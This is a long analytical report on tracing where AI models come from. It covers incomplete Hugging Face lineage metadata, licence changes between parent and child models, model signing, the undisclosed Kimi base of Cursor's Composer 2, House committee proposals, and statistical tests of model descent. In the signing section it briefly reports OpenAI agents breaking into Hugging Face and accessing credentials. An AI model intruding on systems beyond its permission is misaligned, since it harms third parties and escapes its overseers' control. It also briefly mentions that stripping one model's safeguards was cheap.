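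From 21 May 2027, plants outside the EU that receive its waste will also have to pass an audit showing that they meet equivalent standards. Auditors could miss a second warehouse in Malaysia as easily as they missed one in Seattle, so putting trackers in some shipments as well would be sensible.

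## How model repositories record where a model came from

Nobody runs an equivalent of the waste-tracking systems e-Manifest and DIWASS for model weights. The closest thing to a public record of which models derive from which is on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and it consists mostly of what uploaders choose to write. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,922,385 in August 2025, so the site has grown by nearly 3,000 models a day, far too many for its staff to check by hand.

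### The model card and the base-model field

An uploader can attach a model card, a text file that should describe the model, its intended uses and limits, the training settings and data, and any test results. Cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to *Building a model card*, part of Hugging Face's online course. The card begins with a block of labelled fields that the website can read, including one for the base model. Someone who has quantised Kimi K3 would enter its identifier there, and someone who has merged two models would list both. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, unless the uploader states this. Many software libraries add some of the card's fields automatically during the upload.

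Following the base-model entries from child to parent produces a family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for a snapshot of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The tree for one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have derivatives of their own. If IBM found a fault in the original, it could use the tree to find the 146 other models to check. It could not find out who was running them, because the public pages show how many times a model has been downloaded but not by whom.

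*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the base-model field as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". A derivative with a blank field doesn't appear in its parent's tree. In August 2024 davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed the missing entry for a quantised copy of a Llama model (*Add base_model metadata*), and the owner accepted it. IBM's developers accepted a similar suggestion for one of their own models. Hugging Face also organised a volunteer sprint to fill in more blanks. These owners seem to have forgotten the field, and a prompt during the upload might have been enough to remind them.

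A false entry is harder to fix, since it stays up until somebody notices. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They say such cases come to light when "someone with the right skills happened to spend a weekend on it". GAO found that illegal dumping also came to light mostly by chance, through tips. Investigators of models have an advantage, though, because they can often infer lineage from the weights themselves.

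### How much of the lineage is missing

Of the 1.9 million models that Jewitt and colleagues counted, 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named a training dataset. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also reports that fewer than 30 per cent specified a parent. A model trained from scratch has no parent to declare, and its blank field looks the same as that of an undeclared fine-tune, so these figures don't show how many uploaders left out a parent. American regulators had a similar difficulty with factories that had never registered, which might have had no hazardous waste or might have been dumping it. Hugging Face could at least separate the two groups by requiring uploaders either to name a parent or to state that there is none.

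Studies disagree about how many models have cards. Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over half of models have no card and in another that over 60 per cent have none, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per cent. The 67 per cent figure is probably more reliable, because that study requested each model's card individually. But having a card doesn't guarantee useful information, since the shortest is eleven characters long. A parent's card is on average about twice the length of its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have a card with wording that suggests software wrote it. Automatic cards may be better for tracking descent, since software is less likely than a person to omit the name of the model it has just loaded.

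Horwitz and colleagues want a "Model Atlas", a map of all models in which each link from parent to child also records the training data and settings. Most of that map would be blank today, so they propose using machine learning to infer what is missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and derivation method were empty. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict them from the tags on a model's page and from its configuration file, which lists the settings needed to load it. A quantised model's file, for example, tends to include extra settings for quantisation. The predictions increased the number of lineages whose methods the researchers could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. They are useful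 for studying the whole population of models, but are a poor substitute for a record of any one model, particularly if its maker has a reason to edit the configuration file.

In a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them, only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). About 7 per cent of the invited publishers and 5 per cent of the invited users took part. People who answer a long survey on this subject probably care about it more than most, so the true shares may well be lower.

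Recording the immediate parent is usually enough, since models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them account for only 7 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A recall requires the full chain, because one blank parent field cuts off every model below it. If the field had been blank for either of the two Granite fine-tunes with derivatives, that model's entire branch would have been missing from IBM's tree, even if the parent of every model further down had been recorded correctly.

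### Licences that change from parent to child

Licences are a useful test of whether information survives a handover, because the maker of a derivative model often has a legal duty to pass them on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15 per cent of them. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. For instance, when the child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such conditions, so someone who reads only the child's label would not learn about Gemma's.

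Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain many of the errors, since the site offers uploaders a menu of the most common licences and it is easy to pick a familiar one. Either way, the errors tend to remove obligations, as false waste codes did in Campania, though we have far less reason to suspect fraud here.

In the study of missing metadata, 34.8 per cent of the licence sequences were incompatible before the researchers filled in the missing metadata and 36.8 per cent afterwards. The most common conflict was between a parent model with a non-commercial licence and a child whose licence allowed commercial use. The small difference between the percentages suggests that lineages with incomplete records are not much worse than documented ones, although the second percentage depends on the accuracy of the predicted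 licences.

Even a model with a correct licence label often lacks the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which require anyone redistributing the work to include the licence text, and 95.8 per cent lacked the full text. Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Of 116 models and datasets from Google, none had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models that did have both, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. If legal notices are lost this easily, voluntary notes about a model's safety testing probably would be too.

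### What a model signature proves

A model signature only shows whether the files someone has downloaded are the ones a named party signed. Google (2025) points out that one team typically trains a large model and another fine-tunes it before it goes into an application, so the files change hands several times. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common specification for signing model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a defence against tampered models.

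The signing software first runs every file in the model through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, and puts the results in a list. (Programmers call this list a manifest, but it has little in common with a waste manifest, since nobody signs it on receipt.) The developer signs the list with a secret key and, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, can store the signature next to the model. A person who downloads the model runs software that checks the signature with the developer's public key. The software also hashes the files again and reports an error if the results differ from the list, as they will if even one byte has changed.

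Developers can also sign without keeping a long-term key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties a certificate to the developer's identity and makes it valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

The same sensitivity that exposes tampering makes the signature useless for derivatives. Suppose a model has four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash function starts from zero and, for each weight in turn, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The model's hash is 252. If fine-tuning changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the hash becomes 283. Quantising the original by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of five gives 10, 5, 30 and 5,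 which hash to 562. The developer signed a list containing 252, so neither derivative matches it.

In practice, developers use hash functions such as SHA-256, which give a fine-tuned model a hash no more similar to its parent's than an unrelated model's would be. Even converting the weights to another file format produces new hashes. A user therefore can't learn anything about a derivative from its parent's signature. Adapters are a partial exception because they leave the base model's files unchanged. A user can check those files against the original signature, but the adapter needs its own signature.

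A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer made the model. Anyone could download an open-weight model, rename it and sign the files, and every later signature check would succeed. The signature does protect against somebody altering the files after publication, including on the repository's own servers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents accessed internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Users of signed models could have checked for tampering themselves by verifying the signatures.

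OpenSSF has proposed that repositories sign models automatically during upload and display a "signed" status. That would get many more models signed, but it would also make the repository's systems a more valuable target. An intruder who could sign in other people's names might pass off an altered model as genuine until somebody noticed the unexpected log entry. Users might also take "signed" to mean "safe", when for a fine-tune it would mean only that a particular account had uploaded those files.

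### Signed statements linking child to parent

The maker of a derivative therefore needs to sign the new files and state which model they came from. On the discussion page of Sigstore's model-signing project, a developer called ralphbean describes three statements that could accompany a model: the model signature, a description of how the model was built, and an AI bill of materials. All three can use the same signed format. ralphbean asks whether the model signature should include the hashes of other statements. If it did, replacing one of them later would break the signature.

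The bank that fine-tunes a licensed model and gives the result to a contractor would sign a statement listing the hashes of the original and of its own version, along with the method it used. The contractor would do the same after quantising the bank's version. Anyone with both statements could follow the hashes back to the original developer, even if the model had been renamed. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended essentially the same practice for waste, with a carrier who mixes several loads citing the old manifest numbers on the new manifest.

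The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) strongly recommends that model makers publish signed claims of this kind, but a signed claim can still be false. When a factory hands drums of waste to a carrier, both sign the manifest, and each has some interest in the other's figures being right. The developer of an open-weight model, however, usually doesn't know when someone fine-tunes it, so only the maker of the derivative signs the claim.

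A repository could do part of the second signer's job. It could check that the parent's hashes belong to a real model, which would catch typing errors and invented parents. It could also repeat a merge or simple quantisation, since these steps are normally deterministic and should produce files with the same hashes if the maker has recorded the exact software and settings. Fine-tuning involves too much random variation for this check, so the repository would have to rely on the maker's statement. A false statement would at least carry the maker's name, which matters to a company with customers and assets but hardly at all to an anonymous account.

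### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials puts the same information into a standard form that software can read and compare. For the bank's model, it would give the name and version, the licence, the base model, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the software libraries. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both began as ways of listing the components of ordinary software. According to Jewitt and colleagues, SPDX has added AI profiles that represent models, datasets and the relationships between them. CycloneDX treats a model as another component, with its own origin and licence obligations. Having the information to record matters more than which format is used.

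Neither format is widely used for AI yet. The survey of publishers and users describes bills of materials for AI as lacking both large-scale adoption and tool support. According to the study of missing metadata, the standards will remain "theoretical concepts" until someone can recover the missing data. If a model card's base-model field is empty, a bill generated from that card will lack the entry too. A law requiring such bills, which the House chairmen's proposal might lead to, would not by itself supply the missing entry.

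The survey also shows why publishers may be slow to supply it. Publishers thought they would benefit most from tools that make releasing a model easier, while users wanted better documentation and more openness about dependencies. The publisher does the work but downstream users get most of the benefit, much as a factory fills in a waste manifest to protect people who live near a dump. Automation seems the most promising answer. Fine-tuning software has to open the parent's files anyway, so it could hash them then and write the result into the bill automatically.

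## Composer 2 and Kimi: a derivative model whose origin was not declared

In March 2026, Anysphere, a San Francisco company, launched Composer 2 as the flagship model in its coding tool, Cursor. Anysphere had made it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the launch announcement, credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" and names no base model. Some uploaders on Hugging Face leave out the base model because they forget, but Anysphere can hardly have forgotten. A specialist might have wondered which model the run started from, though most customers probably assumed that Anysphere had built the whole model.

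### The clue in Cursor's traffic

Cursor sends its users' requests to a server, so users never receive Composer 2's weights and could not compare them with Kimi's. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a debugging program and found the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part clearly refers to Kimi K2.5. The letters "rl" usually stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well, and "0317" is probably 17 March. Fynn posted the discovery within hours of the launch.

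Anysphere could easily have removed this clue. Fynn said such interception was blocked for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and Anysphere soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. If it had done so before the launch, the public might have learned about Kimi much later.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to name Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team in a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) quotes, and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

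VentureBeat suggests two motives for Anysphere's silence: investors valued the company at $29.3 billion partly because they saw it as an AI research company, and a Chinese base model was awkward to advertise to American businesses. Both motives are plausible but speculative. Anysphere promised to name the base model next time. On the day Composer 2.5 was released in May, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) identified its base as the same version of Kimi K2.5, so customers no longer depended on someone intercepting the traffic.

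### How much Anysphere changed

Later in March, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained the choice. It gives test results for three Chinese candidates: Kimi, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi did best on a test of coding knowledge, at 83.2 per cent, but DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. The report also mentions how efficiently Kimi ran on the team's systems.

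Anysphere then trained Kimi further in two stages. The first used a large dataset of mostly code and ended with a short round of training on selected coding tasks. The second used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model edited files, ran commands and received rewards for correct, concise code. This training could change any of the 1.04 trillion weights, so Composer 2 is a derivative model, not just Kimi with new instructions.

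Composer 2's improvement over Kimi depended on the test. On CursorBench, which Anysphere built from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi scored 65.1 when Anysphere ran the test but 73.0 by Moonshot's own measurement, so the improvement on this test may have been very small.

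Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's training. That means Anysphere used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, which answers Fynn's dismissive summary that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". But a share of computing is a poor measure of what a model inherits. For Composer 2.5, handyai gives Anysphere's share as 85 per cent, or about 5.7 times Moonshot's if Moonshot's part is counted in the same way. Moonshot's share therefore fell from 25 to 15 per cent, although both models started from the same weights.

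Heavy computing also does not necessarily change the weights very much. Anysphere had to send updated weights to its servers after every step of reinforcement learning, and it found that the changes from one step compressed to a few gigabytes, a small fraction of the full model's size. Many small steps can add up, so this does not show how different the finished model is.

### Whether Anysphere broke any rule

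The most likely breach is of Kimi's licence. Kimi K2.5 has the same display clause as Kimi K2, and the clause also covers derivatives in products that earn more than $20 million a month. Natural 20, a newsletter, puts Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. If the clause applied, Kimi's name had to appear in the product itself, so naming it in a technical report would not have been enough.

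However, the commercial partnership may have replaced the public licence with other terms. Moonshot's statement does not identify the parties to that partnership or explain what it required of Cursor. Moonshot, the obvious party to enforce the clause, had publicly approved of the use. A breach seems possible, but nobody has established one.

Customers had a reasonable complaint whatever the contract allowed, because a business with a policy against Chinese models could have unknowingly broken that policy by using Composer 2. But American companies were free to use Chinese models, as Slashdot noted in July 2026. They probably had no general duty to name the ones they used, since the government was still considering a disclosure requirement that November. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the 50 pages in the House committees' November report and found no allegation in them that Anysphere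 had broken the law.

### What the House committees could trace

The committees began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They published the results, titled *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November, by which time SpaceX had bought Anysphere.

Their first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are common in American business but hard to track, because a company can download one without any relationship with the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. An investigator would therefore find no payments to Alibaba or Moonshot in their accounts, whereas English investigators tracing who took a restaurant's rubbish can at least look for the carrier's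 invoice.

The committees instead cite the Chinese share of downloads from the leading model repository, which was 41 per cent over the preceding year. Downloads are at best a rough guide to use, because an engineer may try a model for an afternoon and never open it again, while a company may serve millions of customers from a single download.

DoorDash's answers show how much a company can report if it keeps its own records. Its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had authorised and used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost it $5,000 or more to run. That threshold makes sense for a company reporting its main uses, but it would be too high for a safety register, since removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model cost less than that.

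DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. The committee chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. Given DoorDash's estimates, that comparison seems rather strained for a company that knows where its models are. The estimates are less reassuring for a company that has bought a product with an undeclared base model, because it can't start replacing a model it doesn't know about.

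### What the chairmen propose

The chairmen warn in the foreword to their report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. Their 12 recommendations include the model provenance standard and the AI bill of materials, which is meant to help buyers see which models a product contains.

Composer 2 is close to the ideal case for both. Anysphere knew which base model it had used, so it could have filled in the entry in seconds. It also had a name, an address and paying customers, so a false entry would have carried real risks. Disclosure rules would probably work best on established companies that sell to other businesses, just as the waste manifest works best on companies that have already registered.

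The chairmen would also keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A narrow waiver process would allow exceptions to the federal ban. Such a ban needs a clear rule for derivatives. If it covered only files released by Chinese companies, a contractor could fine-tune Kimi briefly, rename it and keep using it. Extending the ban to every descendant would exclude Composer 2 despite all of Anysphere's additional training, and perhaps also an American merged model with a minor Chinese component. A waiver that depended on tests of the finished model would be a sensible compromise, but the tests would need funding.

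Contractors would also lose some of the best open-weight models. In the ranking the committees used, the highest American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen had already acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation, in their letter to DoorDash (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They now want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

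Congress was already considering a milder approach. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 27 August, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and other risks. Evans' summary does not mention any duty on companies to say which models they use, so a Cursor customer could read an assessment of Kimi and still not know that Cursor was using it.

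### The plan for public notices

Three people told Reuters that the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

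Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American service providers. Its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can use a small number of models heavily. Customers could not tell from a notice that only listed models which ones handled their messages.

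John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the idea as an important step in managing the risks. The Chinese Embassy objected to politicising trade and technology. Reuters describes the plan as a "name and shame" campaign, which raises a more practical problem. The more an honest notice would embarrass a company, the more reason the company has to leave out a Chinese base model, just as a higher landfill tax gives a carrier more reason to misdescribe its load. If the notice named the base of every model, American or Chinese, it would carry less stigma and companies might answer more honestly.

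### Whether origin indicates risk

The case for disclosure is strongest where the base model has a known fault. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A programmer using Cursor might never think to test for this fault without knowing that Composer 2's base model was Chinese. The finding does not show that Kimi or Composer 2 has the fault.

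Other evidence in the report is weaker. The committees found Chinese military procurement documents that called for some of the same model families that American companies use. But armies and businesses also use the same operating systems, and military use of a model does not make another copy unsafe for customer support. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. An American product that sent its data to a badly protected server could be much riskier.

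Companies that retrain a model can also object that the finished model is no longer the one its first developer released. Thomson Reuters said it had "substantially retrained" its Qwen model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. That kind of training is suited to addressing concerns about political influence, although outsiders have only the company's word that it worked. Anysphere retrained its model mainly to improve coding. Its additional evaluations covered ambiguous prompts, following instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. These seem unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only when someone mentions a sensitive subject.

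A model's origin therefore seems useful for deciding what to test, but a poor substitute for testing. This is a better argument for telling buyers about the base model than for a ban. The chairmen could reply that tests may miss a fault that a developer has deliberately hidden. That is a fair reason for extra caution in a power station or a military network, but a much weaker one for a chatbot that helps people change a holiday booking.

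A wider ban on publishing or downloading weights would also raise a free speech problem in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts might treat weights differently because nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code, although researchers do publish and study them. The proposed contract ban is easier to defend because it limits only what the government and its contractors use, and everyone else could still download Kimi.

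## Tests that detect whether one model descends from another

The public learned where Composer 2 came from because Anysphere had left Kimi's name in its traffic. Researchers have developed statistical tests that don't depend on such a slip. Training leaves unintended traces in a model, and a fine-tuned version usually keeps many of them. Some tests use the weights to detect these traces. Others need only the suspect model's answers, so they also work on closed-weight models.

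### What "independent" means

A provenance test usually starts by assuming that the suspect model's developer trained it independently of the base model. The tester measures how strongly the two models resemble each other and calculates a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least that strong if the assumption is true. A p-value of 0.001 means that about one in a thousand pairs of independent models would look at least this similar. The probability that the suspect is a copy also depends on how likely copying was before the test, so a p-value of 0.001 doesn't make it 99.9 per cent.

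Before training a model from scratch, developers fill its weight tables with random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if both trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs, as in distillation.

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions from 2026, defines provenance differently. Two models share provenance only if their weights are connected through further training, mechanical changes such as quantising or merging, exact copying, distillation, or a chain of these steps. Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that don't count as shared provenance. For example, Llama 2 and Open LLaMA have the same architecture and vocabulary, but their developers trained each from scratch. Including distillation is odd in a definition about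 weights, since the new model may contain none of its teacher's. Two careful testers could also reach opposite verdicts on a distilled model because they use different definitions.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit (2026) is a free tool for comparing models whose weights are available. It starts with the configuration files, which describe how each model is laid out. Many unrelated models have the same layout, so when the files don't settle the matter the kit examines the weights themselves. It uses five signals:

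- the geometric relationships between the model's numerical representations of words and word fragments
- the sizes of those representations, which partly reflect how often each word appeared in training
- the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- the way the overall strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the correlation between individual weights in matching layers, which should be close to zero for independent models.

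The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the dividing line. It leaves vocabulary out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same one.

Cisco tried the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and classified 107 correctly. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. These appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it wrongly linked none of the unrelated pairs. But 56 unrelated pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. A tool that wrongly linked 5 per cent of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 56 of them (0.95⁵⁶).

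A score of 0.70 also has no probability attached. Zhu and colleagues get an exact p-value from a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations with their own weights, and their order is arbitrary. The starting weights are random, which makes every order equally likely, and standard training methods treat all the units alike. If two models are independent, the first unit in one is no more likely to resemble the other's first unit than its seven-hundredth. In a fine-tuned model, the first unit still resembles its parent's first unit.

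In the simplest version of the test, the tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 results, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matches follow the original order. It can produce far smaller p-values without millions of shuffles.

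Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture. Among the 210 possible pairs, the faster version of their test identified all 69 that were related, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

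The exact test works only when both models have the same architecture, and a simple alteration that leaves the suspect's answers unchanged can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test based on relationships inside each model that such alterations should preserve. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. It can also trace parts of a model. It identified which layer of Llama 3.1 8B each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models came from. This would be useful in a recall, since a fault might be in only some of the parts that a derivative inherited.

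### Traces of the training order

A tester who lacks the suspect model's weights can look for traces of the order of the base model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Developers normally shuffle the training data, and a language model retains passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The tester takes passages from the base model's training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. If the probabilities tend to rise with the passages' position in the training order, the suspect model probably descends from the base model.

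The p-value is valid because the base model's developer shuffled the training data at random. An independent model may have learned from the same web pages, and the two models may both predict a famous speech well, but the independent model cannot reflect the order of a shuffle it has no connection to. Any correlation with that order would be due to chance, and the tester can calculate how likely it is. For example, four passages can come in 24 orders, so an independent model has a one in 24 chance of ranking them in exactly the training order.

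Real correlations are much weaker than that, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With *n* passages, the correlation for an independent model varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*n*. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 passages, which could easily happen by chance, but ten standard deviations with a million passages, which almost never would.

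Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on just over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-values were around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three fine-tunes with the weakest results had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. One Pythia model is documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its probabilities closely follow the order of the version with duplicates (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

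Tests that only compare answers lack this protection against false matches. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied one such test to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The pair's similarity score was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 that a fine-tune scored against its parent. The test would have declared the two models related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from data that both models had probably seen, which may have increased the agreement. Still, many developers train on the same public data, so such false matches are a realistic danger.

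The researchers estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for the palimpsestic test to reach a p-value below 0.001, at a cost of about $179 at one OpenAI model's prices in May 2025. The test can work even when a service returns text without probabilities. Another version works on text that is already published, but it needs either several hundred thousand tokens or repeated retraining of part of the base model.

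A bigger obstacle is that the tester must know the order of the training data, which many developers would rather keep secret. Moonshot could in principle test Composer 2 this way, but an outsider could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. A court would also need to be sure that the developer hadn't made up the order after seeing the suspect model's outputs. Developers could easily rule that out by publishing a hash of the order when they release the model.

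### Comparing answers

Two tests from 2026 need no training data. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tries to identify a target model's ancestors from a pool of candidates. It gives every model up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and measures how far each candidate's continuations differ from the target's. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than the pool's average, the test adds it to the set of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the comparison. It stops when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than average.

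The benchmark has 455 models from Hugging Face, with lineages up to three generations deep. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method found both 96 per cent of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. Other methods test each candidate separately, so every extra candidate is another chance to pick the wrong model, and their results got worse as the pool grew. However, the largest models in the benchmark had 3 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many.

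Given enough prompts, the method guarantees that the set will include all the true ancestors with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. That is useful for a recall, where missing an affected model may be the worst mistake. It is much less useful for an accusation, because the null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the target, and an unrelated model can be unusually close if its developer used similar data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools are more likely to contain such models. They also propose using the p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", where a high value supports a developer's claim of innocence. This seems too generous, since the real parent may be missing from the pool.

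*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that two models share. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which text was copied from which by comparing inherited variants. The method searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 on which the base model keeps choosing the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. The tester then asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders, making 160 queries, and counts how often it gives the base model's answer. In one example, a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model agreed on ten.

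Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. The best of four rival methods found 19.4 per cent. Much of that gap came from differences in how the base and suspect models received their prompts. When every model got plain prompts, the best rival found 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent. Stemma also did well when the suspect model had different instructions or settings, as it might in a commercial product. Zhang and colleagues warn against using its score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

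### Searching a whole repository

Suppose an investigator tests all 2 million models in a repository to find every descendant of a dangerous model. The test finds all 500 descendants and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other models. That is about 2,000 false flags, so about one in five of the roughly 2,500 flagged models is a descendant.

With Stemma's published error rates, the same search would find 439 of the descendants and wrongly flag about 20,000 other models, so only about one flag in 47 would be right. California had a similar problem when it tried to match waste manifests by computer, because clerical errors hid any real dumping. The published benchmarks also do not show that any of the similarity tests achieves a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Showing that with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false positives, and Stemma's benchmark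 has 672.

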